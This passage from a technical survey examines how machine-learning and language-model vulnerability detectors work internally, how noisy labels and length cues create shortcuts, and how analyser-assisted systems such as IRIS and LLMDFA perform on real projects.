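For B, the study first used tokens from statements that can be dangerous, such as memory operations and array accesses. The median overlap with M, the top-ranked tokens, was between 10 and 20%. Since M and B were the same size, an overlap of 20% means a third of the top-ranked tokens belonged to such statements. The study then used the paths that the analyser Infer reported as leading to a bug, which are closer to a taint flow. The median overlap with these paths was 5% or less for attribution. The study gives no figure for randomly chosen tokens, so it is unclear how much better than chance these overlaps are.

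Focusing more on dangerous statements did not always improve detection either. When the researchers copied those statements to the start of the input, overlap rose for every model, partly because the copies counted as bug tokens. F1 improved in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 9.57 points, but CodeBERT's F1 on BigVul fell from 40.7 to 38.1.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, without changing the model. In *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) used probes to test seven models, including CodeBERT, StarCoder and Code Llama. The probes received the activations for two pieces of a program and had to predict whether the pieces were connected in the syntax tree, by data or control dependency, or in the control-flow graph.

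The probes were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Scores for syntax exceeded 0.7 in many layers. CodeBERT reached over 0.6 on data and control dependency, though it was not trained on data-flow graphs. Control flow was the hardest to recover, and the larger models did not do much better.

These results show that even small models carry some information about data dependencies. But two statements with a data dependency usually mention the same variable, so a probe might succeed largely by matching names. The probes also cannot show whether a vulnerability detector would use this information.

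### Encoded and used information

Here h stands for a model's activations, z for a property of the code, such as whether a taint flow exists, and f for the rest of the network, which turns h into a verdict.

- The model *encodes* z if a simple function g can recover it: g(h) ≈ z.
- The model *uses* z if changing only the part of h that carries z changes the verdict f(h).

A model can encode a property without using it. Weissberg and colleagues could read a function's size from the activations, for instance, but that alone did not show that size influenced the verdict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe may pick up a feature that merely correlates with the property. The main methods therefore support different conclusions:

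| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and attribution | Find the tokens with the most weight | Which code is associated with the verdict |
| Probe | Predict a property from the activations | The model encodes the property, or something correlated with it |
| Ablation | Remove part of the activations | The verdict depends on that part |
| Interchange intervention | Replace part of the activations with the same part from another program | That part carries information that determines the verdict |

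*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) counts an interchange intervention as successful if the swap reverses the verdict when the two programs should get different verdicts and leaves it unchanged when they should get the same one. This is a stricter test than ablation, because general damage to the network would also change verdicts that should stay the same.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a task outside programming, that a model can encode information but make little use of it. Gemma-2-9B labelled factual statements true or false. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output reversed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe reversed only 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

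A signal that reliably predicts errors may not help much in correcting them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), some internal directions predicted incorrect code with an F1 of 0.82, but steering the model along directions chosen for correction fixed only 4% of errors and broke 15% of the code that had been correct.

### Does a model look for signs of safety?

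*Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, May 2026) applied ablation to vulnerability detection. The study examined Gemma-2-2b, a model with 2 billion parameters and 26 layers, on 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from PrimeVul. It compared the model's *attention heads*, which distribute attention among tokens. The five heads that differed most between the two groups all focused more sharply on safe functions. The researchers concluded that these heads detect signs of safe code, such as bounds checks, and that the model flags a function when those signs are missing.

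They then replaced the activations of whole layers with average values and switched off smaller parts:

| Part removed | Vulnerable functions judged correctly | Safe functions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One attention head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The first row is 100% because the researchers tested only functions that the intact model had judged correctly. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those were all the functions it judged correctly, the intact model had found 35% of the flaws.

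Removing layer 11 clearly has an effect. Afterwards, the model flagged 6% of the vulnerable functions and, if it still gave valid answers, about 35% of the safe ones. This is strange, because a model that had only lost its ability to recognise flaws should flag both groups about equally often. Tiwari and colleagues checked that their model still gave valid answers after each ablation and compared the effect with random removals, but Al Atiiq and colleagues report neither check.

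The last row contradicts their explanation. The head in layer 0 is one of the five that supposedly recognise safe code. If the model flags functions when these heads show little activity, switching one off should cause false alarms. Instead, the model missed 38% of the flaws it had previously found and still cleared 95% of the safe functions.

Function length could explain why the heads seemed to focus on safe code. The study ranks heads by the score

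I = (mᵥ − mₛ) + ½(Hₛ − Hᵥ)

where m is the highest attention weight, H is the entropy, which measures how widely the attention spreads, and v and s stand for vulnerable and safe functions. A head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens recognises nothing, and it has m = 1/n and H = ln n. If safe functions had 100 tokens and vulnerable ones 260, its score would be

I = (1/260 − 1/100) + ½(ln 100 − ln 260) ≈ −0.48

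The top-ranked head scored −0.49. Vulnerable functions in PrimeVul tend to be longer, and the study reports no control for length. Real heads do not spread their attention evenly, so this calculation does not prove that length caused the result. A more direct test would insert an irrelevant bounds check into a vulnerable function and see whether the heads respond and the verdict changes. Al Atiiq and colleagues did not try this, though they suggest that attackers could.

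### Ranking a pair and judging one function

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, looked for information about vulnerability in eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. They used C functions from before and after a repair, including 1,618 pairs in the main dataset. They subtracted the average activations of the repaired versions from those of the vulnerable versions to get a direction in activation space. The vulnerable version lay further along this direction in 87 to 88% of the pairs they had not used to calculate it.

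A linear classifier did much worse when it had to judge each function separately. Its AUROC was at most 0.648, where guessing gives 0.5. With s for the score, vᵢ for the vulnerable version in pair i and rⱼ for the repaired version in pair j, the two measures are

share of pairs ranked correctly = P(s(vᵢ) > s(rᵢ))

AUROC = P(s(vᵢ) > s(rⱼ))

The first compares two versions of the same function, while the second mostly compares unrelated functions. Suppose two functions have these scores:

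| Function | Vulnerable version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| B | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The vulnerable version scores higher in both pairs. But the repaired version of A scores far above the vulnerable version of B, so no single threshold separates the vulnerable versions from the repaired ones. The AUROC is 0.75 because a vulnerable version outscores a repaired one in three of the four possible comparisons.

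The 87 to 88% is therefore a ranking accuracy rather than a detection rate. The models produced no verdicts, and the researchers needed labelled pairs to find the direction. Such a ranking could still be useful in code review, where both the old and new versions are available.

It is also unclear whether the direction represents vulnerability. Repairs often add similar code, so the direction may partly separate edited functions from unedited ones. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and say a comparison with edits unrelated to security would help, but such data are scarce for C. Vulnerable code in the main dataset was also 20% longer on average. After a correction for length, the linear classifier's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.66, but the researchers give no corrected figure for the ranking of pairs.

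In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025), probes did better with larger models and reached 82% accuracy when the prompt also contained labelled examples, so 0.648 is not an upper limit on how well probes can perform.

### Removing the direction

Melo and colleagues did not intervene in the models, so their study cannot show whether the information influences a verdict. Li and colleagues intervened in DeepSeek-14B, using security tasks that included injection flaws. They first had the model reread its own written reasoning and trained probes to recognise whether it identified a vulnerability, traced the data flow or assessed exploitability. The probes' AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only what the model had just read.

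The researchers then removed the direction for identifying a vulnerability while the model worked on 59 tasks. This changed 15 verdicts, while removing each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11. Two runs without any removal gave identical text, so variation between runs does not explain the changes. The result suggests that the model uses information along this direction, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.051). A changed verdict could be an improvement or a new mistake.

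They did not remove the direction for tracing data flow, which would have been closer to a test of taint tracking. An interchange intervention on the earlier pair of SQL variants, where one escapes `name` and the other escapes the unused `city`, would be even more precise. If swapping the activations that represent the escaped variable also swapped the two verdicts, while swaps between two safe variants changed nothing, that would be direct evidence that the model uses the data flow.

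## How training data creates shortcuts, and whether better training removes them

Labeling hundreds of thousands of functions by hand would take too long, so most training sets take their labels from past repairs, usually commits (recorded changes to a project) that fix a security flaw. This method labels the old version of every function the commit changed as vulnerable, and labels the new versions and all unchanged functions as safe. BigVul, ReVeal and DiverseVul all follow this rule.

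The rule mislabels functions when a commit does more than repair the flawed one. Suppose a programmer fixes an overflow by adding a buffer-size argument to a function. Every caller must then change too, and the rule labels them all vulnerable. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* checked 300 functions labeled vulnerable, 100 each from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. It confirmed 151, rejected 146 and could not decide on 3. Of the rejected functions, 71 had changed only to fit a repair elsewhere, 41 came from commits that fixed no flaw, and 34 had unrelated changes such as new comments or spacing.

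Wrong labels limit the score an ideal detector can reach. If only a share *a* of the "vulnerable" labels is correct, a detector that flags exactly the real flaws has a measured recall of *a*. Even with perfect precision, its F1 is 2a / (1 + a). The table gives this limit, using the labels the two researchers confirmed. Ding and colleagues report lower label accuracies, partly from an earlier study, which would lower the limit further.

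| Dataset | Correct labels, Ding and colleagues | Correct labels, *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* | Highest F1 for an ideal detector | Best published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 39% | 56 | 96 |
| Devign | 24% | 47% | 64 | 68 |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% | 79 | 48 |

A detector that scores 96 on BigVul must have flagged most of the functions wrongly labelled vulnerable. It has learned to predict which functions a security commit touches, which is different from finding flaws. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, because even if half the labels were correct, a detector that flagged only functions with real flaws could score at most 67.

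Synthetic collections such as Juliet avoid this problem because their programmers write each flaw on purpose. But Juliet's function names and comments reveal whether the code is flawed unless researchers remove them, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Duplicates and a collapsing score

Copies of the same function in the training and test data can also inflate a score. After removing differences in spacing, Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul also occur in its training data, compared with 18.9% in CVEfixes, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. BigVul also contains identical functions with opposite labels, because it includes versions from both before and after a commit. Random splitting causes a subtler leak, because one commit often repairs the same mistake in several functions, and some of these can end up in the training data and others in the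 test data.

To build PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues merged four older collections, removed duplicates and applied stricter labeling rules. A function counts as vulnerable only if the security commit changed no other function, or if the public description of the flaw names either the function or its file, provided in the latter case that the commit changed no other function in that file. They used the oldest 80% of the data for training and the newest 10% for testing, and kept functions from the same commit in the same set.

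StarCoder 2 did far worse on this data:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Pairs right (%) | Pairs reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.3 | 35.2 | 2.2 |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The usually quoted drop from 68.3 to 3.1 reflects both a cleaner test and a move to unfamiliar data. Comparing the first row with the last is fairer, and the score still falls by 50 points. On BigVul, the model even did well on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. A paired test therefore does little to rule out shortcuts if duplicates or stray spaces reveal which version is which.

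PrimeVul's cleaner labels did not remove every shortcut, since length is a stronger cue there than in BigVul. Bian and colleagues strengthened the length cue in BigVul's training data and also tried leaving out the repaired versions of functions. The percentages show how often CodeBERT then scored the vulnerable version of a function higher than the repaired one.

| BigVul training data | All pairs | Repairs adding over 15% in length | F1 |
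|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.2% | 82% | 0.572 |
| Stronger link between length and label | 52.7% | 61% | 0.559 |
| No repaired versions | 47.8% | 51% | 0.572 |
| Both changes | 45.3% | 44% | 0.571 |

This is good evidence that the data causes the shortcut, because the model and the test stayed the same. Repaired functions are useful in training because they give the model examples of long, safe functions. F1 barely changed in any of these runs, so a developer who watched only F1 would not have noticed the damage.

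### What one function can reveal

Even with perfect labels, a function alone may not contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable. Of 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from leading venues between 2020 and 2024, 88% asked a model to judge a single function. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, the two researchers therefore checked whether anyone could have recognised the 151 confirmed flaws from the function alone. They judged that every one required outside information, usually the behaviour of another function or the values that callers pass in.

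They also took 90 functions labeled "safe" and tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded with 82. For example, a function that uses a pointer without checking it crashes if a caller passes a null pointer.

This standard is strict. When the missing check could have gone in either the function or its caller, the researchers counted the function as vulnerable, which makes dependence on callers more common. An unchecked pointer is also evidence of risk, though not proof, so a model given only the function can reasonably estimate the probability of a vulnerability, as a reviewer would. But once it has used that evidence, it can improve its score further only by using correlations in the dataset.

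Some of those correlations are very simple. The researchers trained a conventional classifier on word counts, ignoring word order. It took half an hour on a laptop and reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul. On Devign its F1 was 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 for flagging everything. Its accuracy there was 63%, though, clearly above the 52% for calling everything safe. On DiverseVul its F1 of 0.11 was hardly better than that of flagging everything.

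Word counting still outperformed four neural models on PrimeVul, although the DiverseVul result might suggest that cleaner datasets defeat it. In Bian and colleagues' tests, a classifier that only weighs identifiers and symbols by frequency had an F1 of about 0.27, while CodeBERT, UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 scored between 0.22 and 0.23. This does not prove that the neural models count words too, but they gained no measurable advantage from seeing the code in order.

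### Why training finds the shortcut first

A shortcut can win even when the data does contain the answer. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for a small artificial problem. The problem happens to match a simple question about sanitizers. Suppose a program escapes either `name` or `city` and then puts one of the two into a query:

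- x₁ is +1 if the program escapes `name`, and −1 if it escapes `city`.
- x₂ is +1 if the query uses `name`, and −1 if it uses `city`.
- y is +1 if the program is vulnerable, which happens when the two differ, so y = −x₁x₂.

Knowing only x₁ or only x₂ says nothing about the label. Now add a surface cue x₃, such as whether the program is long, that agrees with the label except in a share λ of cases. The average products with the label are

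E[y·x₁] = E[y·x₂] = 0, and E[y·x₃] = 1 − 2λ.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. At the start, the cue provides a clear direction for these adjustments and the two real features provide almost none, so the weight on the cue starts far ahead and grows exponentially. The network soon becomes confidently correct on every example where the cue agrees with the label, and those examples then hardly affect further training. If nearly all examples are of this kind, the remaining training signal is too weak for the network to learn the real rule.

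LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a two-layer network then classifies almost every example correctly when the cue agrees with the label and almost every example incorrectly when it disagrees. This happens within the training time that would be enough to learn the rule if the cue were absent.

The theorem's setting is very different from that of real code models. It covers a small network that starts from random parameters, whereas a code language model has already trained on vast amounts of code. The theorem also requires a nearly perfect cue, with λ shrinking towards zero as the input grows. Function length is much less reliable, since fewer than one in ten of even PrimeVul's longest functions are vulnerable. In simulations with a weaker cue, some parts of the network learned the rule later, while others kept the shortcut. The result makes it plausible that code models learn surface cues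 first, but it does not show that they remain stuck on them.

### Training on edited copies

If the cue and the label always occur together, one remedy is to add examples that separate them. In *VISION*, Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025) did this for improper input validation (CWE-20), a broad category in which a program accepts outside data without adequate checks. They took functions from PrimeVul and had GPT-4o-mini make a small edit to each that reversed its label. They then trained a network that takes as input a graph of the program's syntax, control flow and data flow.

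The final collection has 13,778 original functions and an edited copy of each. The table shows the results for different training mixtures. The last row is calculated for a hypothetical detector that recognises GPT-4o-mini's edits and labels every edited function vulnerable.

| Edited functions in training | Accuracy | Pairs right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
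| None | 51.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 97.8% | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| All | 79.9% | 41.5% | 57.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| *Imaginary edit detector* | 96.9% | 96.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.1% |

The imaginary detector does so well because only 429 of the 13,778 vulnerable functions were originals. GPT-4o-mini wrote the other 97%, and the test functions come from the same collection. The network trained on an even mixture performs almost exactly as a detector of edits would be expected to. With 40% edited functions, however, the network reversed no pairs, so recognising edits cannot fully explain its results in that case.

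Egea and colleagues partly guarded against this shortcut by repeating the rarer kinds of example during training, so that edited code was often safe too. But the safe edited functions came from only about 340 different original functions, few enough for a network to memorise.

The edits can also be easy to spot. In one published example, GPT-4o-mini added a parameter called `user_input` and a comment labeling the vulnerability. Even if the conversion to a graph drops the comment, the parameter name remains. The edit also may not create a flaw, because that depends on what another function does with the value. Separate results for the 3% of test pairs with a real flaw would be much more informative than the overall score.

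### Training on the order of two versions

Bian and colleagues used real repairs instead. Their method, CFVul, adds three things to an encoder such as CodeBERT:

1. It reads the whole function in overlapping windows. CodeBERT normally sees only the first 510 tokens, and in very long functions most repairs lie beyond that point.
2. During training, it penalises the network when the repaired version of a function gets a higher score than the vulnerable one.
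3. The final classifier receives the function's length as a separate input. When judging new code, CFVul replaces the true length with a range of standard lengths and averages the resulting probabilities.

For a vulnerable version v and its repaired version r, the penalty is

log(1 + exp(f(r, L) − f(v, L))),

where f is the network's score and L is a common length that it receives for both. The penalty is small when v scores well above r. CFVul needs pairs only for training and judges new functions one at a time.

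The table compares CodeBERT before and after, listing the old value first. The second column shows how often the vulnerable version scored higher. The third column gives the rank correlation between how much a repair lengthened the function and how much it raised the score, so a positive value means the model rates longer code as riskier. The AUROC measures how well the model separates vulnerable functions from safe ones of similar length.

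| Dataset | Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with added length | AUROC, similar lengths | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 41.9% → 59.4% | +0.32 → −0.05 | 0.670 → 0.675 | 0.225 → 0.193 |
| BigVul | 60.2% → 69.9% | −0.40 → −0.55 | 0.890 → 0.896 | 0.572 → 0.590 |
| ReVeal | 47.4% → 58.2% | +0.21 → +0.23 | 0.779 → 0.776 | 0.329 → 0.354 |
| MegaVul | 42.9% → 53.7% | +0.41 → +0.03 | 0.666 → 0.643 | 0.293 → 0.175 |

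On PrimeVul, CFVul largely removed the tendency to rate repaired functions as riskier because they are longer. F1 dropped, but this doesn't count against CFVul, because using length as a cue raises F1 on this test. However, the AUROC for functions of similar length hardly changed, so CFVul mostly removed a bias without getting better at recognising flaws. Padding vulnerable functions with irrelevant comments still usually raised their risk scores.

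Training on pairs can also create the opposite shortcut. Since repairs usually add code, a rule that always rates the shorter version as more dangerous would rank 86% of PrimeVul's test pairs correctly. CFVul does not seem to follow this rule on PrimeVul, because it did worst, at 48%, on the repairs that added the most code. The shortcut looks more likely on BigVul, where the correlation was already negative and became stronger. When Bian and colleagues increased the weight of the penalty on PrimeVul, the share of correctly ranked pairs rose to 64%, but the correlation fell to −0.23 and the AUROC for similar lengths dropped to 0.60.

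### Adding and removing protection

Tan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ObliVul*, built the comparison into the detector itself. ObliVul starts from a static analyser's alarm and extracts the part of the program graph that concerns it. A small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, then lists the conditions on which safety depends, such as a length check before a copy. The system discards conditions that it can't match to the graph and tests the others in two directions. With q for the estimated risk of the alarm, it calculates

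- Δ⁺ = q − q⁺, the drop in risk after it adds a missing protection, and
- Δ⁻ = q⁻ − q, the rise in risk after it removes an existing one.

In the C function `copy_name`, adding the check `if (n >= size)` should lower the risk, and deleting the check from the repaired version should raise it again. ObliVul makes these changes in the graph without running the program. A final classifier combines the evidence from all alarms in a function.

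On 422 pairs from PrimeVul, ObliVul got 59.7% right and reversed 12.6%. It found 87% of the flaws and flagged 40% of the repaired functions. Tan and colleagues also measured how much the two-way test contributes:

| Version of ObliVul | Right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two-way test | 14.2% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Only adding protection | 8.5% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
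| Adding and removing protection | 9.0% | 90.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Both, with most other evidence restored | 43.4% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 14.9% |
| Complete test | 58.1% | 29.6% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

The two-way test alone made the results slightly worse. The improvement came only after Tan and colleagues restored other evidence they had withheld from the second and third versions, including items they call "pair-prior" and "patch-quality".

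The column of zeros is suspicious because the final system flagged the repaired version of all 53 vulnerable functions it missed. If it judged each function separately and flagged 40% of repaired functions, the chance of this would be practically zero. The verdict on one version seems to have influenced the verdict on the other. Tan and colleagues say that the system does not use the repaired version during testing, but they also describe "pair-adjusted" scores that combine the outputs for both versions. If the main result relies on those scores, ObliVul was tested on an easier task than a developer with a single function would face.

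The results on a second dataset do not have this pattern. After further training on Linux kernel code, ObliVul got 79% of 97 pairs right, reversed none and called both versions safe in 9%. Tan and colleagues also used it to select Linux kernel code for manual review and found four flaws, and the Linux project has accepted repairs for three. This is useful practical evidence, but we can't tell how precise the system is without the number of alarms they reviewed.

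### Fine-tuning that only moves the threshold

*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Its benchmark, CWE-Trace, has 834 samples from the Linux kernel, half vulnerable and half repaired. Two reviewers checked every sample and kept the related functions and definitions that a reader needs to understand it. The flaws in 206 samples became public in 2025 or later, after most of the models' training data ends.

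They tested eight models without further training, including CodeLlama 7B and GPT-4.1-mini. They also fine-tuned three models on each of five vulnerability datasets, producing 15 variants. Guessing would score 50%. CodeLlama without fine-tuning scored highest, at 52.1%, and the best fine-tuned variant reached 50.4%.

Scores near 50% can hide very different behaviour. On the older samples, DeepSeek-R1 7B found 96% of the flaws but cleared only 4.5% of the repaired code, while GPT-4.1-mini found 6% and cleared 94%. Fine-tuning could move a model from one extreme to the other, as the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the older samples show:

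| Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on | Flaws found | Repaired code cleared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.2% | 68.2% | 49.7% |
| MegaVul | 22.0% | 77.7% | 49.9% |
| PrimeVul | 1.0% | 97.8% | 49.4% |
| LineVul's dataset | 0.3% | 89.8% | 45.1% |
| VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% | 48.9% |

The share of flaws found ranges from almost none to 90%, but the average never rises above chance. Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that fine-tuning moves the threshold for raising an alarm without changing the model's decision policy. They also argue that the original model's bias largely determines the result. The Llama figures support only the first conclusion, because the training data clearly changed the direction of the bias.

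Other comparisons support this. Qwen3-4B appeared to improve by 28 to 39 percentage points, but mainly because it had originally declined to answer most questions. It improved about as much on flaw types that were missing from its training data as on those that were present. Most of the older flaws also appear in at least one of the training sets, but this didn't help the models, partly because those sets often attach a flaw's catalogue number to the wrong function.

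CWE-Trace is weaker evidence against fine-tuning in general. Zibaeirad and Vieira report that accuracy was also close to chance in a balanced check on training data. Models that have not learned their training examples cannot be used to test whether successful training leads to understanding. StarCoder 2's F1 of 68 on BigVul shows that other training runs do fit their labels. The 15 variants also share one training method, which adjusts a small set of added parameters in a single pass through the data, and all models had to answer without worked examples.

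Larger models have made more progress on paired tests without any such fine-tuning, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when Pinzger and colleagues let it search the project. General ability and access to the rest of the code may therefore matter more than changing what a model learns from isolated functions.

### Telling a learned rule from a new shortcut

A higher score after training has at least two explanations, and each of these methods has its own likely shortcut:

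| Training method | Shortcut that could produce the result | Test that would distinguish them |
|---|---|---|
| VISION | Edited code is vulnerable | Add harmless edits by the same language model, and score real flaws separately |
| CFVul | The shorter version is vulnerable | Use pairs in which the repair removes code |
| ObliVul | One of the two versions must be vulnerable | Submit only one version of each function |
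| Ordinary fine-tuning | None, only a different alarm threshold | Compare the ranking of functions by risk, not just the verdicts |

A decoy edit would be the most useful general test. For each real repair, a researcher would make a second edit of the same size and style that leaves the flaw in place, such as a length check on the wrong variable. This extends the idea behind the six SQL variants to real repairs. A detector that follows the data should stop flagging the code much more often after the real repair than after the decoy. The decoys must come from a different process than the training examples, or the detector could learn to recognise them too. Training on one set of projects and flaw types and testing on another would make memorisation less likely. If the difference between repairs and decoys stayed large under these conditions, a learned rule would be the more plausible explanation.

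## Handing the tracing to analysers, execution and agents

Taint analysers can trace data for a language model, and running a program shows directly what happens to an input. The model can then concentrate on questions that analysers handle poorly, such as which of a project's own functions are dangerous and whether a reported flow matters.

### The model names the endpoints and CodeQL follows the data

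CodeQL looks for flows between the sources and sinks on its lists, and no list covers the functions that each project writes for itself. IRIS, a research system for Java, uses a language model to fill this gap:

1. The system collects every method that the project defines or imports.
2. The model labels methods and their parameters as possible sources or sinks.
3. The system inserts these labels into a CodeQL query for one type of flaw.
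4. CodeQL searches for flows from a source to a sink.
5. The model reviews each reported flow and rejects those it considers harmless.

For the SQL example, the model would only have to identify the web request as a source and `db.execute` as a sink. CodeQL would determine the effect of `name = "guest"` by its own rules, whatever the variables are called. Names can still influence the second and fifth steps, where the model decides what a method does and whether a flow is dangerous.

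In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues tested IRIS and ten other systems on known flaws in real projects. They first posted the study in January 2026 and later added newer models. The table adds up their results for 105 Java flaws of four types: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and code injection. Codex and Claude Code, the general coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, searched the projects without a dedicated analyser.

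| System | Flaws found | Warnings | Warnings per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alone | 17 | 211 | 12.4 |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 43 | 801 | 18.6 |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 33 | 443 | 13.4 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 60 | 117 | 2.0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 275 | 3.4 |

CodeQL finds about two to two and a half times as many flaws when a language model names the sources and sinks. Many of its misses therefore come from its own lists of them rather than from how it follows data. IRIS raised far fewer warnings with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4, but it also found ten fewer flaws.

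Both agents did better than IRIS. Their lead may be partly due to memorisation, because the flaws come from published benchmarks and may have been described in the models' training data. The researchers switched off internet search, but that doesn't remove what the models memorised in training. They also counted a warning as false if it didn't match a known flaw, so a few of the "false" warnings may point to real flaws that nobody has recorded.

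### Tracing in small, checked steps

LLMDFA leaves more of the tracing to the model but divides it up. The model names sources and sinks, and the system then follows the data from each source along every possible path. When a path reaches a sink, the system checks whether the program can actually take that path. A path can run only if all the conditions along it can be true together:

c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ is satisfiable.

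Z3, a program that solves such logical problems, can decide this for many kinds of condition. Consider this variant of the SQL example:

```
if role == "visitor":
    name = request.args["name"]
else:
    name = "guest"
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
if role == "admin":
    db.execute(query)
```

The visitor's text reaches the database only if `role` is both "visitor" and "admin", which is impossible, so the program is safe. An analysis that ignores the conditions would raise a false alarm. Z3 can rule out the path if it receives the right conditions.

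Small steps are attractive because errors accumulate along a chain. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chain is right only about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it is right about 90% of the time.

In Li and colleagues' test on 39 cases of command injection and cross-site scripting, LLMDFA found none with GPT-4 and one with GPT-5.4. Nearly all the misses occurred because the model named the wrong sources and sinks. LLMDFA gives the model a few example sources and sinks, and the model tended to suggest functions resembling them instead of the project's own. IRIS avoids this by going through every method, and it found 13 of the same 39 flaws with GPT-4. Because LLMDFA rarely got as far as tracing a real flaw, its result is weak evidence of how well it traces data when it starts from the right place.

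Exploring every path is also slow and expensive. With GPT-4, LLMDFA averaged 33 hours and $62 per project, compared with under four hours and $3 for IRIS, although IRIS's averages include six projects that LLMDFA did not scan.

### The analyser reports a flow and the model judges it

A model can also take over after the tracing is finished. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (Ni, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) studied packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. Its analyser, NodeMedic-FINE, runs a package with a marked input and records each operation on the way to a call that executes a system command or code. It then tries to construct an input that demonstrates the flaw.

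The researchers collected 1,883 packages for which the analyser had reported a flow. NodeMedic-FINE had produced a working demonstration for 644 of them. Two researchers judged the remaining 1,239 by hand, which brought the number of exploitable packages to 1,250. They noticed three recurring kinds of false alarm:

- The package checks the input and rejects dangerous characters, but the analyser does not model the check.
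- The package converts the input into something harmless, such as a number, but the analyser keeps it tainted.
- The package passes the input to a command as a separate argument, so the system never interprets it as part of the command line. This was the most common kind.

The best model, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, had an F1 of 0.915 on 189 test packages. Since 137 of those packages were exploitable, accepting every report would give an F1 of 0.841. Accepting only the flaws that NodeMedic-FINE had demonstrated would give 0.676, because it missed about half of the exploitable packages.

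The benefit is clearer for the 119 test reports without a demonstration, of which 67 are exploitable and 52 are not. A reviewer who followed the model's ranking would find 90% of the exploitable ones by reading 74 reports, and would skip three quarters of the false alarms. Reading 74 reports at random would find only about 62% of the exploitable ones.

Another of the study's headline results is that the model keeps 99.2% of the exploitable flows at a precision of 0.8. This is less impressive than it sounds, because accepting every test report would keep all of them at a precision of 0.72. These figures imply that the model rejects roughly 18 of the 52 false alarms.

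These scores show that the model is useful for sorting reports, but they are weak evidence that it follows the data. The analyser has already established the flow, and the model sees only 1,024 tokens of code around the sink. It could recognise many of the most common false alarms by the name of the call, since `spawn` normally passes arguments separately and `exec` does not. In these cases the name is a good reason for the verdict. Sanitizers that don't work would be a harder test. In one exploitable package, the programmer removes only the first quotation mark from the input, so a model that assumed any sanitizer works would wrongly dismiss the report.

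### Which errors remain in whole projects

Li and colleagues also ran their systems on 24 current projects or parts of projects, including pieces of Linux. No list of flaws exists for this code, so they had Codex label 6,442 warnings as real or false, then checked 621 of the labels by hand and found 94% correct. Codex was also one of the systems under test, which could have biased the comparison, but the hand check included all 44 of Codex's own warnings.

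Codex classified 5,896 warnings as false and assigned each a main cause. The table shows the share of warnings that were false for five systems and breaks the false ones down by main cause. RepoAudit uses a model to explore paths through C and C++ code and judge whether each is dangerous.

| System | False warnings | Misjudged role of a call or variable | Missing context from other functions | Path that cannot run | Overlooked check or sanitizer |
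|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit, GPT-5.4 | 95% | 75% | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| IRIS, GPT-4 | 98% | 88% | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| IRIS, GPT-5.4 | 79% | 55% | 5% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 42% | 19% | 17% | 18% |
| CodeQL | 85% | 16% | 36% | 36% | 9% |

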